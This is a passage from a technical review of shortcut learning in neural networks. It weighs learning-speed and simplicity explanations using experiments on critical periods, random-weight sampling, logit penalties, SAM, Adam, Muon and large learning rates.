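The network is thus more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of size and class distance. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once it is about 24% larger than the core cue. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the predictions. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together.

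The linear half of the theorem is also consistent with the four-to-one split. In terms of the original cue values v₁ and v₂, the theorem's function for the linear network is proportional to a₁²μ₁v₁ + a₂²μ₂v₂, so a cue twice as large still gets four times the influence. Rescaling a cue in the way the theorem describes multiplies this function by a constant, which doesn't change the sensitivity measure.

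#### What scaling holds fixed

Changing a cue's size barely changes the description of a linear rule, so the experiments of Hermann and colleagues are evidence against the view that description length alone determines reliance. But size also affects the weight norm, as in the earlier example of faded colours. Covering more pixels has a similar effect. If an object stays in one place, quadrupling its area halves the weight norm needed to detect its colour. The speed explanation and a complexity explanation based on weight norm therefore predict effects in the same direction in all these experiments.

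Hermann and colleagues also varied how deeply a cue was hidden, by passing the core value through one or more random network layers before adding it to the input. Networks preferred the less deeply hidden cue. The random layers make the core cue harder to recover by almost any measure, so this result cannot distinguish between the explanations.

The state of the network before training can also help predict which cue it will use. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive image features a linear classifier could read more accurately from the untrained network. The network already partly computes such a feature, so it has less left to learn. How accurately the feature can be read depends on the architecture and the random initial weights as well as on the rule itself, so it can't be predicted from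 the rule alone.

### The same cues in a different order

An experimenter can reverse the order in which a network learns cues without changing the cues or their sizes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to report two features of a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was one of the values. The hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even (the four-value parity described above).

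The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and eventually its outputs for both were perfectly accurate on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later review by members of the same group, gives the figures as more than 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

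Lampinen and colleagues tested whether learning order caused the gap by training networks on the hard feature to convergence before introducing the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained much more of the variation. Learning order therefore contributed to the gap, along with something else about the features.

Part of the remaining gap came from how the researchers measured the hard feature. A network can compute a parity through many intermediate steps. For two inputs, it might detect "either" and "both" and subtract one from the other, or it might detect each of the two unequal combinations separately. These methods produce different activity in the hidden layer, and measuring only the final parity misses much of it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variation the 16 possible combinations of the four relevant inputs explained together, which captures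 any function of those inputs.

| Training order | Only the parity counted | All 16 input combinations counted |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | The easy feature dominates | A large gap remains |
| Hard feature first | The gap narrows, but the easy feature still dominates | The gap vanishes, and the hard feature is sometimes slightly ahead |

Neither change removed the gap by itself, but the two together did. If simplicity gave the easy feature a fixed advantage in the hidden layer, some of the gap should have remained after both changes. The 2025 review attributes most of the gap, rather than all of it, to the two factors.

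The experiment examines how the network represents the features, not which one it chooses to use, because each feature has its own output and label. Learning the easy feature cannot lower the error on the hard feature's output, so gradient starvation in the usual sense cannot occur. The variation explained by the easy feature even increased while the network was learning the hard one. The amount of variation a feature explains also does not indicate how much the outputs depend on it. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden activity along each feature's direction, reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing those about the easy one.

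The feature an image classifier learns fastest is not always the one it represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, and every network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Convolutional networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, represented shape most strongly, while those without them represented colour most strongly. When images contained three objects and each property had only two possible answers, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

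To test which cue a network uses, an experimenter would first train it on the parity alone, then add the easy cue as a second predictor of the same label. If gradient starvation is strong and the network is already confident when the easy cue appears, it would keep using the parity.

### Critical periods

Research on critical periods comes closer to this test. A critical period is a time early in development when a temporary loss of input has a permanent effect. For example, a kitten with one eye covered during this period may permanently lose vision in that eye. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) looked for the same effect in networks with two sources of input.

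One experiment split each CIFAR-10 photograph into a left and a right half. The network processed the halves in separate early layers and added their outputs together. For the first part of training, the right half was blurred by reducing its resolution to a quarter. The network then trained for another 180 epochs on sharp images.

To measure the result, they held one half of the input fixed, varied the other and recorded how much each unit in the final hidden layer changed. If V_L is the variation that the left half causes and V_R the variation that the right half causes, the score for a unit is

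(V_L − V_R)/(V_L + V_R).

A unit's score is 1 if it responds only to the left half and −1 if only to the right. After ordinary training, most units had scores near 0. After a long enough period of blur, most units responded only to the left half, even after 180 subsequent epochs of training with both halves sharp.

Over the whole data set, the two halves are equally informative and equally complex, so a fixed ranking by complexity can't explain a preference for either. The early blur gave the left half an advantage that persisted. This is good evidence that the course of training can determine which source a network uses.

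This experiment differs from the two-cue problem because the halves of a photograph contain partly different information, so a network that ignores one half loses some accuracy. The loss was small compared with the change in the hidden units, because one half is usually enough to identify the object. A second difference is that Kleinman and colleagues measured the hidden units rather than which label the network chose when the two halves showed different classes.

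The same blur caused more lasting damage in deeper networks. In theory, a one-layer linear model trained with squared error shows no such effect if its inputs are uncorrelated, because the inputs then don't interfere with each other. In a two-layer linear network, removing one input prevented the network from learning another at first, but the network later recovered. Kleinman and colleagues attribute the permanent effect in nonlinear networks to the shape of the loss, which prevents the networks from undoing what they learned early on.

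#### Competition or loss of plasticity

A permanent effect could also come from a general loss of plasticity, as Brown and Young noted about their maze-running agents. This can be checked in a simpler model. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained a linear network that adds the outputs of two parallel pathways, A and B, which receive the same input. They stopped all learning in B for a while, then let both pathways learn.

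Suppose that the pathways must together contribute 10 to some output, that each has two layers with equal weights, and that each contributes 0.01 at the start. Under squared error, a contribution K grows at the rate

dK/dt = 2K · (10 − K_A − K_B).

The expression in brackets is the remaining error. If both pathways learn freely, each ends at 5. If we freeze B until A reaches 1, A is then 100 times as large as B. Both then grow by the same percentage at every moment, so they keep that ratio and end at about 9.9 and 0.1. If we freeze B only after both have reached 5, nothing changes, because there is no error left. With more layers, the larger contribution grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio increases.

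Simulations of a four-layer network followed the same pattern. When Kleinman and colleagues froze B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. Freezing B midway through training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and freezing it from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect. Networks with tanh and ReLU neurons behaved similarly.

In another simulation, they froze B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning one feature. After the freeze ended, B learned only that feature. B could still learn, which rules out a general loss of plasticity in the model. It did not learn the other features because A had already removed the error, which supports the mechanism behind gradient starvation.

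The simulation does not show that order changes which cue a network uses, because both pathways receive the same input and the network computes the same function either way. The 2022 experiment uses different inputs but does not test the network with a feature missing.

A 2022 result also suggests competition. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise actions from two frames of a video, but for part of training they took the frames from unrelated videos. When they did this early in training, final accuracy fell by up to 20%. The effect largely disappeared when they trained the network to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames before training it to recognise actions. Reconstruction requires information from both frames, so one frame cannot remove the training signal for the other.

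### The same task with different random seeds

Changing only the random seed leaves the complexity of each rule unchanged. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained many copies of a small convolutional network to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of each training image always indicated the right label. The test images had no such pixel, and Monin recorded when accuracy on them first fell persistently more than 5 percentage points below accuracy on images with the pixel.

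Depending on the seed, networks showed the gap almost immediately, only after a long period of normal progress, or not at all within 12,000 steps. Monin then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the gap would appear within the next 200 steps. Its inputs were nine quantities summarised over the previous 100 steps, including the training loss, the size of the gradient and the network's confidence.

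The predictions were right 74% of the time on a balanced set of cases from new runs. A classifier given only the length of training so far was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. One given only the current values of the nine quantities was right 63% of the time, so their recent history was important. On a fully connected network, the full classifier was right only 58% of the time, but a version that used only the network's confidence and uncertainty was right 65% of the time.

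These results show that events during training affect when a network comes to rely on a shortcut, but they do not separate speed from complexity. Monin did not measure how fast each network learned the pixel alone or the digits alone, and none of the nine quantities is specific to one cue. Differences between seeds are also compatible with the volume argument, since choosing at random among weights that fit the training data will sometimes produce the less common rule.

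The runs with a late gap are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the speed explanation. In many of them, accuracy on images without the pixel rose along with training accuracy for hundreds of steps and then collapsed. These networks had started to learn the digits first and came to depend on the pixel anyway, which looks more like a move towards the simpler rule. But they were still making errors on the digits, so there was still gradient for learning the pixel. Starvation would have stopped them from learning it only if they had already classified almost every training image correctly.

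Monin also used only runs with at least 500 steps before the gap appeared, so that the predictions had enough history. The predictions therefore provide little evidence about networks that learned the pixel straight away, which is where the speed explanation should work best. Testing on images without the pixel also does not show what a network does when the pixel indicates the wrong label, as a conflict test would.

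### Finding a solution without gradient descent

The most direct way to remove the effect of learning speed is to stop using gradients. In guess-and-check, a program repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network fits the training data. No cue is learned before another, so gradient starvation is impossible. If networks found this way tend to use the same cues as networks trained with gradients, learning speed is not needed to explain that tendency.

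Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used training sets small enough for guess-and-check to be feasible and found that it was about as accurate on new examples as ordinary training. Chris Mingard and collaborators, whose work is a basis for the strong complexity explanation, also compared gradient descent with random sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that Chiang et al.'s tasks were very simple.

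Later results are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Peleg and Hein, who criticised the design of the earlier comparison. Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check generalized worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Widening a network improved results with gradient descent but not with guess-and-check.

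#### Where random guessing fails

Alexander and colleagues prove that gradient descent has an advantage in a simplified setting. The task is to recover a table of numbers, W, from a limited set of weighted sums of its entries. W is simple in that it has low rank, meaning a few patterns of rows and columns generate the whole table. The network is a product of several weight matrices, with enough parameters to produce tables of any rank.

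They prove that, with linear or certain other activations, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider. In the limit of infinite width, it does no better on the unmeasured parts of W than a single random draw that ignores the data. In the linear case, this happens because each entry of the product becomes a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. Fitting the measured sums then gives no information about the rest of the table, and low-rank tables are no more likely than other tables that fit.

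By contrast, gradient descent from small initial weights is known to recover low-rank tables well in such networks. Since the volume of the solutions does not favor simple ones, gradient descent's preference for them must come from how it learns. This counts against the claim that gradient descent always behaves like picking at random from the weights that fit the data.

Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues study linear networks with normally distributed weights, rescaled so that their product keeps a constant size. They prove that guess-and-check improves with depth in these networks until its error on the unmeasured parts disappears. Simple tables become more likely in very deep networks because the product of many random matrices stretches inputs mainly along one direction.

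#### Where random guessing works

For ReLU networks, there is a more favourable theory. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from a fixed range, keeping only draws that fit the training data. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, can also compute the correct function. The argument has three main steps:

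1. The small network fits inside the large one in many ways. The small network's neurons must have the right input weights, including weights close to zero from the neurons outside it. The weights into the other neurons are mostly free. Roughly wWD weights are therefore constrained, out of about W²D. If the small network is 10 neurons wide and the large one 1,000, that is about 1%.
2. A function that is wrong on a fraction t of all inputs fits n random training examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.
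3. Once n is much larger than the number of constrained weights, most of the weight settings that fit the data compute nearly the right function.

The resulting error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound depends on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, so learning a simpler function takes fewer examples. Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to data with some wrong labels by constructing a network that computes the simple function and memorises the wrong labels.

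The theorem guarantees a low error on new examples from the training distribution. Colour and shape give the same answers on those examples, so the theorem does not predict which of the two perfect cues a randomly drawn network would use. If detecting colour takes fewer neurons than detecting shape, the colour rule has a larger guaranteed volume, but this is only a lower limit, and the true volume of the shape rule could still be larger.

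#### The missing test with two cues

None of these comparisons seems to have used competing cues. They measure only ordinary accuracy, so agreement between guess-and-check and gradient descent provides little evidence about shortcut learning.

A competing-cue task would suit guess-and-check well, because a few coloured shapes can be enough for a conflict test and random networks fit small training sets fairly often. The experimenter would draw random networks until several hundred fitted the data, train several hundred others by gradient descent, and compare how often each group followed colour on images where the cues conflict, such as a red square. If the trained networks followed colour more often, as gradient descent follows the larger cue more often in the linear two-cue model, the difference would measure how much training adds to the preference that volume already creates.

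## Interventions that slow the dominant cue

If a network follows colour because it learns colour faster, slowing the learning of colour should change which cue it uses. Several training methods should have this effect, although most were developed to make networks more reliable rather than to test the speed explanation. Some add a term to the loss, and others change the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. None of them alters the size of a cue or the order in which the cues appear.

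A method that slows the learning of one cue can also change the solution that training eventually approaches, so the complexity explanation could also account for the result. For each method, we therefore need to know how it changes the relative speeds at which the network learns the cues, whether the network's reliance on them changed, and whether the method also changed which solutions count as simple.

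### A penalty on large logits

Spectral decoupling, the method that *Gradient Starvation* derives from its theory, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ zᵢ².

Because each label is +1 or −1, zᵢ² equals mᵢ², and each example's share of the loss depends only on its own margin. A very wide network has enough weights to set every margin separately. At the minimum, each margin therefore satisfies

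1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) = λmᵢ.

In terms of αᵢ, the probability of the wrong label, this equation is ln((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) = αᵢ/λ. With the logit penalty, the right side contains only the example's own term, whereas under weight decay it was a sum over all the examples.

All the margins are then equal, and each is 3.36 if λ = 0.01. The response to feature j is 3.36 times the sum of its entries Uᵢⱼ, so it no longer depends on the strength of any feature. In the two-example demonstration with an overlap of 0.6, the response to feature 2 stays at 0.67 however strong feature 1 becomes.

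This result, like Theorem 2, describes the end of training. During training, a step on one example still moves the logits of the others, and the network still learns strong features first. The limitation appears in the two-cue linear model, where both weights now grow in proportion to q − λm instead of q. Because this factor is the same for both weights, cue 1 still contributes four times as much as cue 2. Growth stops when the margin reaches 3.36, of which cue 2 contributes 0.67. Without the penalty, cue 2's contribution would have kept growing, though slowly.

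The penalty does more when the shortcut has exceptions. Suppose again that the core cue is always right and the shortcut is right on 90% of examples. Every example can have a margin of 3.36 only if the core cue contributes 3.36 and the shortcut contributes nothing. Without the penalty, the shortcut's weight settles near 1.1. In this model, the penalty changes reliance by changing where the weights settle. It doesn't give the core cue any more gradient at the stage where starvation should matter most. Once the model has learned only the shortcut and the shortcut's weight has stopped growing, the core cue has 36% of its original gradient, as before.

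Penalising the logits also changes which solutions count as simple. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study whitening, which rescales a linear model's inputs so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. They show that the sum of the squared margins is proportional to the squared weight norm in the whitened coordinates. For a linear model with centred inputs, penalising the logits is therefore the same as applying ordinary weight decay after whitening, so using a large cue no longer incurs a smaller penalty than using a small one.

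Holstege and colleagues calculate the effect of whitening on a linear task with noise inputs, similar to Puli and colleagues' task. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, both cues are slightly noisy and there are more noise inputs than examples, the smallest-norm solution after whitening gives the core cue a weight of about 0.97. The shortcut contributes about 0.02, whatever its original size. A defender of the complexity explanation would expect this, because whitening changes the norm that measures complexity.

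### Coloured digits, celebrity faces and later tests

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so even a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%. Colour agreed with the label on 80% of the images in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. The table gives averages over ten runs of 1,000 epochs.

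| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy with the logit penalty | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Cross-entropy alone, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

They then removed the digits and left only the colour, still reversed. Both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour and relied on it when there was no other cue. The network trained with the penalty was less confident. Its predictions had an entropy of 0.41, compared with 0.00 after ordinary training, where 0 means complete certainty. A network with moderate logits for colour can still change its answer when the digit indicates a different one. The penalty therefore limited the influence of colour on the network's predictions but did not prevent the network from learning it.

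The ordinary network may have done badly for reasons other than starvation. Colour predicted the training labels better than the digits did, so even the best classifier for those data would follow colour. The two networks also fitted the training data to very different degrees. The ordinary network's training accuracy of 91.1% is higher than colour and shape together could give, so it must have memorised some of the images. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on the test data, where the conflict was already visible. They therefore present the result as evidence that the penalty can control which features a network learns, not as a fair estimate of its accuracy.

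On the CelebA photographs, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training data, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. This test used a different version of the penalty, (λ/2)(z − γ)², which draws each logit towards a target γ. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned λ and γ separately for blond and dark hair, giving four hyperparameters. Separate targets also shift the threshold between the two answers. A shift towards "blond" would help blond men even if the network relied on gender as much as before, so the improvement may not come from decoupling.

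An independent test in *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) was less encouraging. On images to which the researchers had added one dominant feature, the simple logit penalty gave no improvement. A second version gained 8.5 percentage points over weight decay, but only after extensive tuning, again on the test set. Scores on the standard benchmarks should be read with similar caution, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another.

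### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes two steps for each update. It first moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them:

w̃ = w + ρ · g/‖g‖

w ← w − η · g(w̃),

where g is the gradient at w and g(w̃) is the gradient at the displaced weights. Its inventors wanted to find solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

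In the two-cue linear model, the first step lowers the margin by ρ√5. That raises q, but it raises it equally for both weights, so the cues keep their ratio of four to one. The result differs when the cues have separate detectors with two layers. Suppose that both layers of cue 1's detector have weight 1 and both layers of cue 2's have weight 0.2, so that the cues contribute 2 and 0.04 to the margin. Let the first step displace only the output weights, with ρ = 0.5. Two things change:

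- The margin falls from 2.04 to about 1.03, and q rises from 0.12 to 0.26. Both cues receive more gradient.
- Cue 1's output weight falls by 50% and cue 2's by only 25%. Since an input weight learns in proportion to the output weight above it, cue 1's input weight now grows about 1.3 times as fast as cue 2's in percentage terms. Under gradient descent it would grow twice as fast.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, identified these two effects and tested them separately. In their artificial task, one pair of inputs indicated the label by a straight-line rule, and another pair indicated it by which arm of a spiral the point lay on. Both cues were always correct. The network processed the cues separately, so the researchers could measure how well it classified examples by the spiral alone.

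With gradient descent, the network learned the label perfectly but represented the spiral poorly. With SAM restricted to perturbing the output weights, it represented the spiral better as ρ increased. Springer and colleagues then wrote one training rule that only reweighted the examples and another that only changed the effective step sizes for the two cues. Each rule alone improved the spiral detector by a similar amount, and combining them matched SAM. The second rule is close to an ideal test of learning speed, since the network learns the hard cue faster while the data, the architecture and the weighting of examples stay the same.

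However, the experiments measured whether the network had learned the spiral, not which cue it followed when the two disagreed. The ratio between the actual output weights for the two cues hardly changed with ρ. The network could become much better at detecting the spiral and still answer according to the line.

On image data, Springer and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to the final features for each cue. The table shows its percentage error.

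| Data set | Easy cue, gradient descent | Easy cue, SAM | Hard cue, gradient descent | Hard cue, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| Digits joined to photographs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Digits joined to clothes | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM improved the hard cue on every dataset, though on Waterbirds the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. It usually improved the easy cue too, so it seems to make the network learn both cues more thoroughly rather than hold one back. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the hard cues were gender and background, which are the usual shortcuts, so improving the hard cue there means learning the shortcut better.

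In one tractable case, SAM does not change which solution is simplest. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analyse two-layer linear networks with separate weights for each input, like the two-layer version of the two-cue model. A network trained using SAM with the displacement above approaches the same final direction as one trained by gradient descent, but it relies on minor inputs early in training and shifts to the major ones later. A fixed ranking of end points can therefore explain where such a network would eventually arrive, but not which cue it uses at an ordinary stopping time.

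### Adam and equal steps for every weight

Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Without its running averages, Adam uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the linear two-cue model, sign updates make cue 1 lead by 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The difference is far larger in the two-layer version, where gradient descent from weights of 0.001 gave a ratio of 89 to 1 and sign updates again give 2 to 1. With sign updates, a small weight grows as fast as a large one, so no lead compounds.

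*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The data form three clusters in a plane, one for the first class and two for the second, so the best boundary is bent. Under suitable conditions on the clusters, gradient descent turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis and ends with a straight boundary. Sign updates also produce neurons that point diagonally, so the boundary bends.

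Gradient starvation cannot be the cause of this difference. The proofs use a loss that falls in direct proportion to the margin, so each example keeps the same influence on training however confidently the network classifies it. Even with this loss, gradient descent produced a network that did not use the vertical direction. The cause must be how the neurons turn and grow during training, which is the part of the speed explanation that concerns the early lead.

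Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also compared the optimizers on data with known shortcuts. In the simplest test, a coloured patch in the corner of each picture indicated whether the digit was a 0. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a random batch of examples at each step) and 86% with Adam. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

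The next experiment combined digits with photographs of cars and trucks. The digit matched the label on 95% of the training images, and the photograph matched it on all of them. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 71.0% and 84.7%, respectively. The network trained with Adam had therefore learned better features for the photographs, but before retraining it still followed the digit on most images where the two cues conflicted.

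Their best-controlled experiment used the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues. The core cue had eight steps, and the shortcut was a single input value that was right 90% of the time. They compared the two networks at the lowest training loss that both had reached.

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Correlation of decoded answers with the core cue | 0.51 | 0.87 |
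| Correlation of decoded answers with the shortcut | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The two optimizers reached different functions on the same data with the same architecture. Because the losses match, the SGD network was not simply at an earlier stage of the same process. A ranking of cues that ignores the optimizer cannot predict this difference.

### Muon and equal steps for every direction

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. It splits the matrix into perpendicular directions, as singular value decomposition does, and takes a step of equal size along each one. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyses spectral gradient descent, the idealised form of this rule, on a linear model with squared error.

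In their model, each direction in the data corresponds to one class, and common classes have stronger directions. If pₖ is the share of class k, the average input for each class has length 1 and the noise has variance σ², then the weight for that class ends at pₖ/(pₖ + σ²). Gradient descent approaches this value as 1 − e^(−(pₖ + σ²)t). Under the spectral rule, every weight equals t until it reaches its final value and stops. With σ² = 0.125, these formulas give the following times:

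| Share of the data | Final weight | Gradient descent reaches 90% of it | Spectral rule reaches 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 3.7 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 5.4 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 7.1 | 0.55 |

The units of time differ between the two rules, so only the order within each column matters. Gradient descent finishes learning the rarest class last, whereas the spectral rule finishes learning it first because that class has the smallest final weight. Both rules end with identical weights here, so any benefit for the rare class depends on stopping early.

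Trained networks showed a similar pattern. On digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, Muon improved on the mismatched images earlier than optimizers without the spectral step. On digits joined to photographs, it had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training. It beat Adam early on that task but ended about level with it. Adam did better than Muon on a language task with misleading negation words.

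Equal speeds do not always favour the core cue. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. In training, both the digit and the pixel's position always indicated the correct label. For the conflict test, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. By the end of training, the SGD network's predictions matched the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network's matched the pixel more often.

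Here, changing only the optimizer changed which cue the network used, in an experiment with two perfect cues and a proper conflict test. The result also runs against any measure on which a single pixel is simpler than the shape of a digit, since the SGD network preferred the shape. SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on plain digits when the pixel was faint, but lower accuracy when it was bright. Dragutinović and colleagues explain both results by proposing that SGD concentrates on whichever cue is stronger, while Muon learns them together. However, their curves for the strength of each cue are hypothetical, and they did not train the networks on each cue alone to find out which was learned faster.

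Removing the differences in learning speed can also hurt generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the routing task of Saxe and colleagues with seven groups of inputs and seven of outputs, training on 14 of the 49 routes. The network trained with SGD learned the pathway that all the routes could share and was correct on the untrained routes. The network trained with the spectral rule fitted the trained routes perfectly but failed on the others. The neural race reduction predicts that the shared pathway dominates because it learns faster, so an optimizer that evens out the speeds should weaken its advantage. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) reports a benefit from speeding up a component that networks otherwise learn late, but it also warns that removing the simplicity bias may not help on every task.

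### Large learning rates

The two-cue model treats training as continuous, so a larger learning rate leaves the ratio of the cues unchanged. Any effect of the learning rate on how much the network relies on each cue must come from steps too large for that approximation to hold.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that, on several tasks, larger learning rates gave higher accuracy on test data in which the shortcut carried no information. In the training data, the core cue was always correct and the shortcut was wrong on between 2.5% and 10% of the examples. The tasks included parities, coloured digits, pairs of digits and digits joined to photographs. The image tasks used five architectures, from a fully connected network to a 101-layer image classifier. The researchers normally kept the learning rate constant, used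 no explicit regularization and trained until the network classified every training example correctly.

In the proposed mechanism, the logits first grow quickly. If the network follows the shortcut and its logits all have size k, an ordinary example has a loss of about e^(−k) and an exception to the shortcut has a loss of about k. An exception therefore has about 17 times the loss of an ordinary example at k = 2 and about 750 times at k = 5. Across learning rates, accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from exceptions at any time during training.

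If a simple gradient calculation carries over to real networks, large steps help mainly by making the network unlearn the shortcut. With 90 ordinary examples and 10 exceptions, small steps take the shortcut's logit to 2.20, where the gradients from the two groups cancel. If a few large steps overshoot to 5, the ordinary examples push the shortcut's weight up with a total gradient of 0.6 and the exceptions push it down with 9.9, so the next steps reduce it sharply. But the core cue's total gradient is then 10.5, less than the 18 it receives when the logit is 2.20. The unlearning fits the researchers' suggestion that large updates repeatedly reset the parts of the network that detect the shortcut.

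Large learning rates also produced networks that kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed neurons. By that measure, the networks that relied on the more complex cue were simpler. The learning rate therefore changed both the networks' complexity and their reliance on that cue, and the result does not show which change caused the other.

### A separate loss for the slower input

Another approach leaves the dominant cue alone and gives the slower one an error signal that the dominant cue cannot remove. In the two-cue linear model, we can add a second cross-entropy loss for each cue, computed from that cue's contribution alone and multiplied by 0.7. The weight on cue 2 then grows at the rate

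q(m) + 0.7 · q(c₂),

where q(x) = 1/(1 + e^x). The first term vanishes as the joint margin m grows, but the second depends only on how well cue 2 does by itself. Cue 2 reaches a contribution of 2 after about 10 units of time instead of 4,407. Cue 1 contributes about 3.7 by then, so the model still follows cue 1 on a conflict test. The extra loss makes the model learn the slower cue without making it the preferred one.

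*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to classify items, such as products, that are linked in a network and each have a text and a picture. The system has one branch for text, one for pictures, and a shared branch that combines both with information from linked items, and it averages the three branches' predictions. When the only loss was on this average, the gradient for the text and picture branches rose at first and then collapsed, as expected under gradient starvation. When each of these two branches also had its own loss, the gradient stayed substantial throughout training.

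Yan and colleagues corrupted the dominant input at test time to see what the weaker one had contributed. The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many items of each category the system finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. OGM-GE is an existing method that adjusts the inputs' gradients during training to balance their progress.

| Data set and test | One shared loss | With separate losses | With OGM-GE |
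|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery, both inputs intact | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Grocery, dominant input corrupted | 12.4 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| Toys, both inputs intact | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Toys, dominant input corrupted | 37.7 | 56.0 | 35.6 |
| Reddit, both inputs intact | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Reddit, dominant input corrupted | 49.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 |

The intact scores barely changed, so ordinary accuracy would not have shown the difference. Yan and colleagues suspect that OGM-GE failed because the linked items had already mixed the inputs together. A simpler possible explanation is that multiplying a gradient by a constant does little once q has shrunk almost to zero, whereas a separate loss supplies a new gradient.

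This experiment is a weak test between the two explanations. A network that ignores pictures no longer minimises the loss, because the picture branch has its own loss. Both explanations therefore predict that the network will learn to use pictures. The corrupted inputs also don't provide a conflict test, which would show which input the system follows when text and picture indicate different categories.

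### When speed and the implicit penalty change together

All these experiments are open to the objection that the measure of simplicity changes with the optimizer. Every training method has its own implicit penalty, the quantity that its solutions keep small. For gradient descent on a linear model, this is the sum of squared weights. For Adam, as Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues note, it is the size of the largest weight.

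The two-cue linear model shows that this objection is hard to avoid. For each method, the table gives the ratio of cue 1's contribution to that of cue 2, both during training and in the solution that the method's penalty favors.

| Method | During training | Preferred by the implicit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 (smallest sum of squared weights) |
| SAM | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 (the same penalty) |
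| Spectral rule | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 (the same penalty when there is one output) |
| Sign updates | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 (smallest largest weight) |
| Gradient descent with steps a tenth as large for w₁ | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 (w₁² counts ten times as much as w₂²) |

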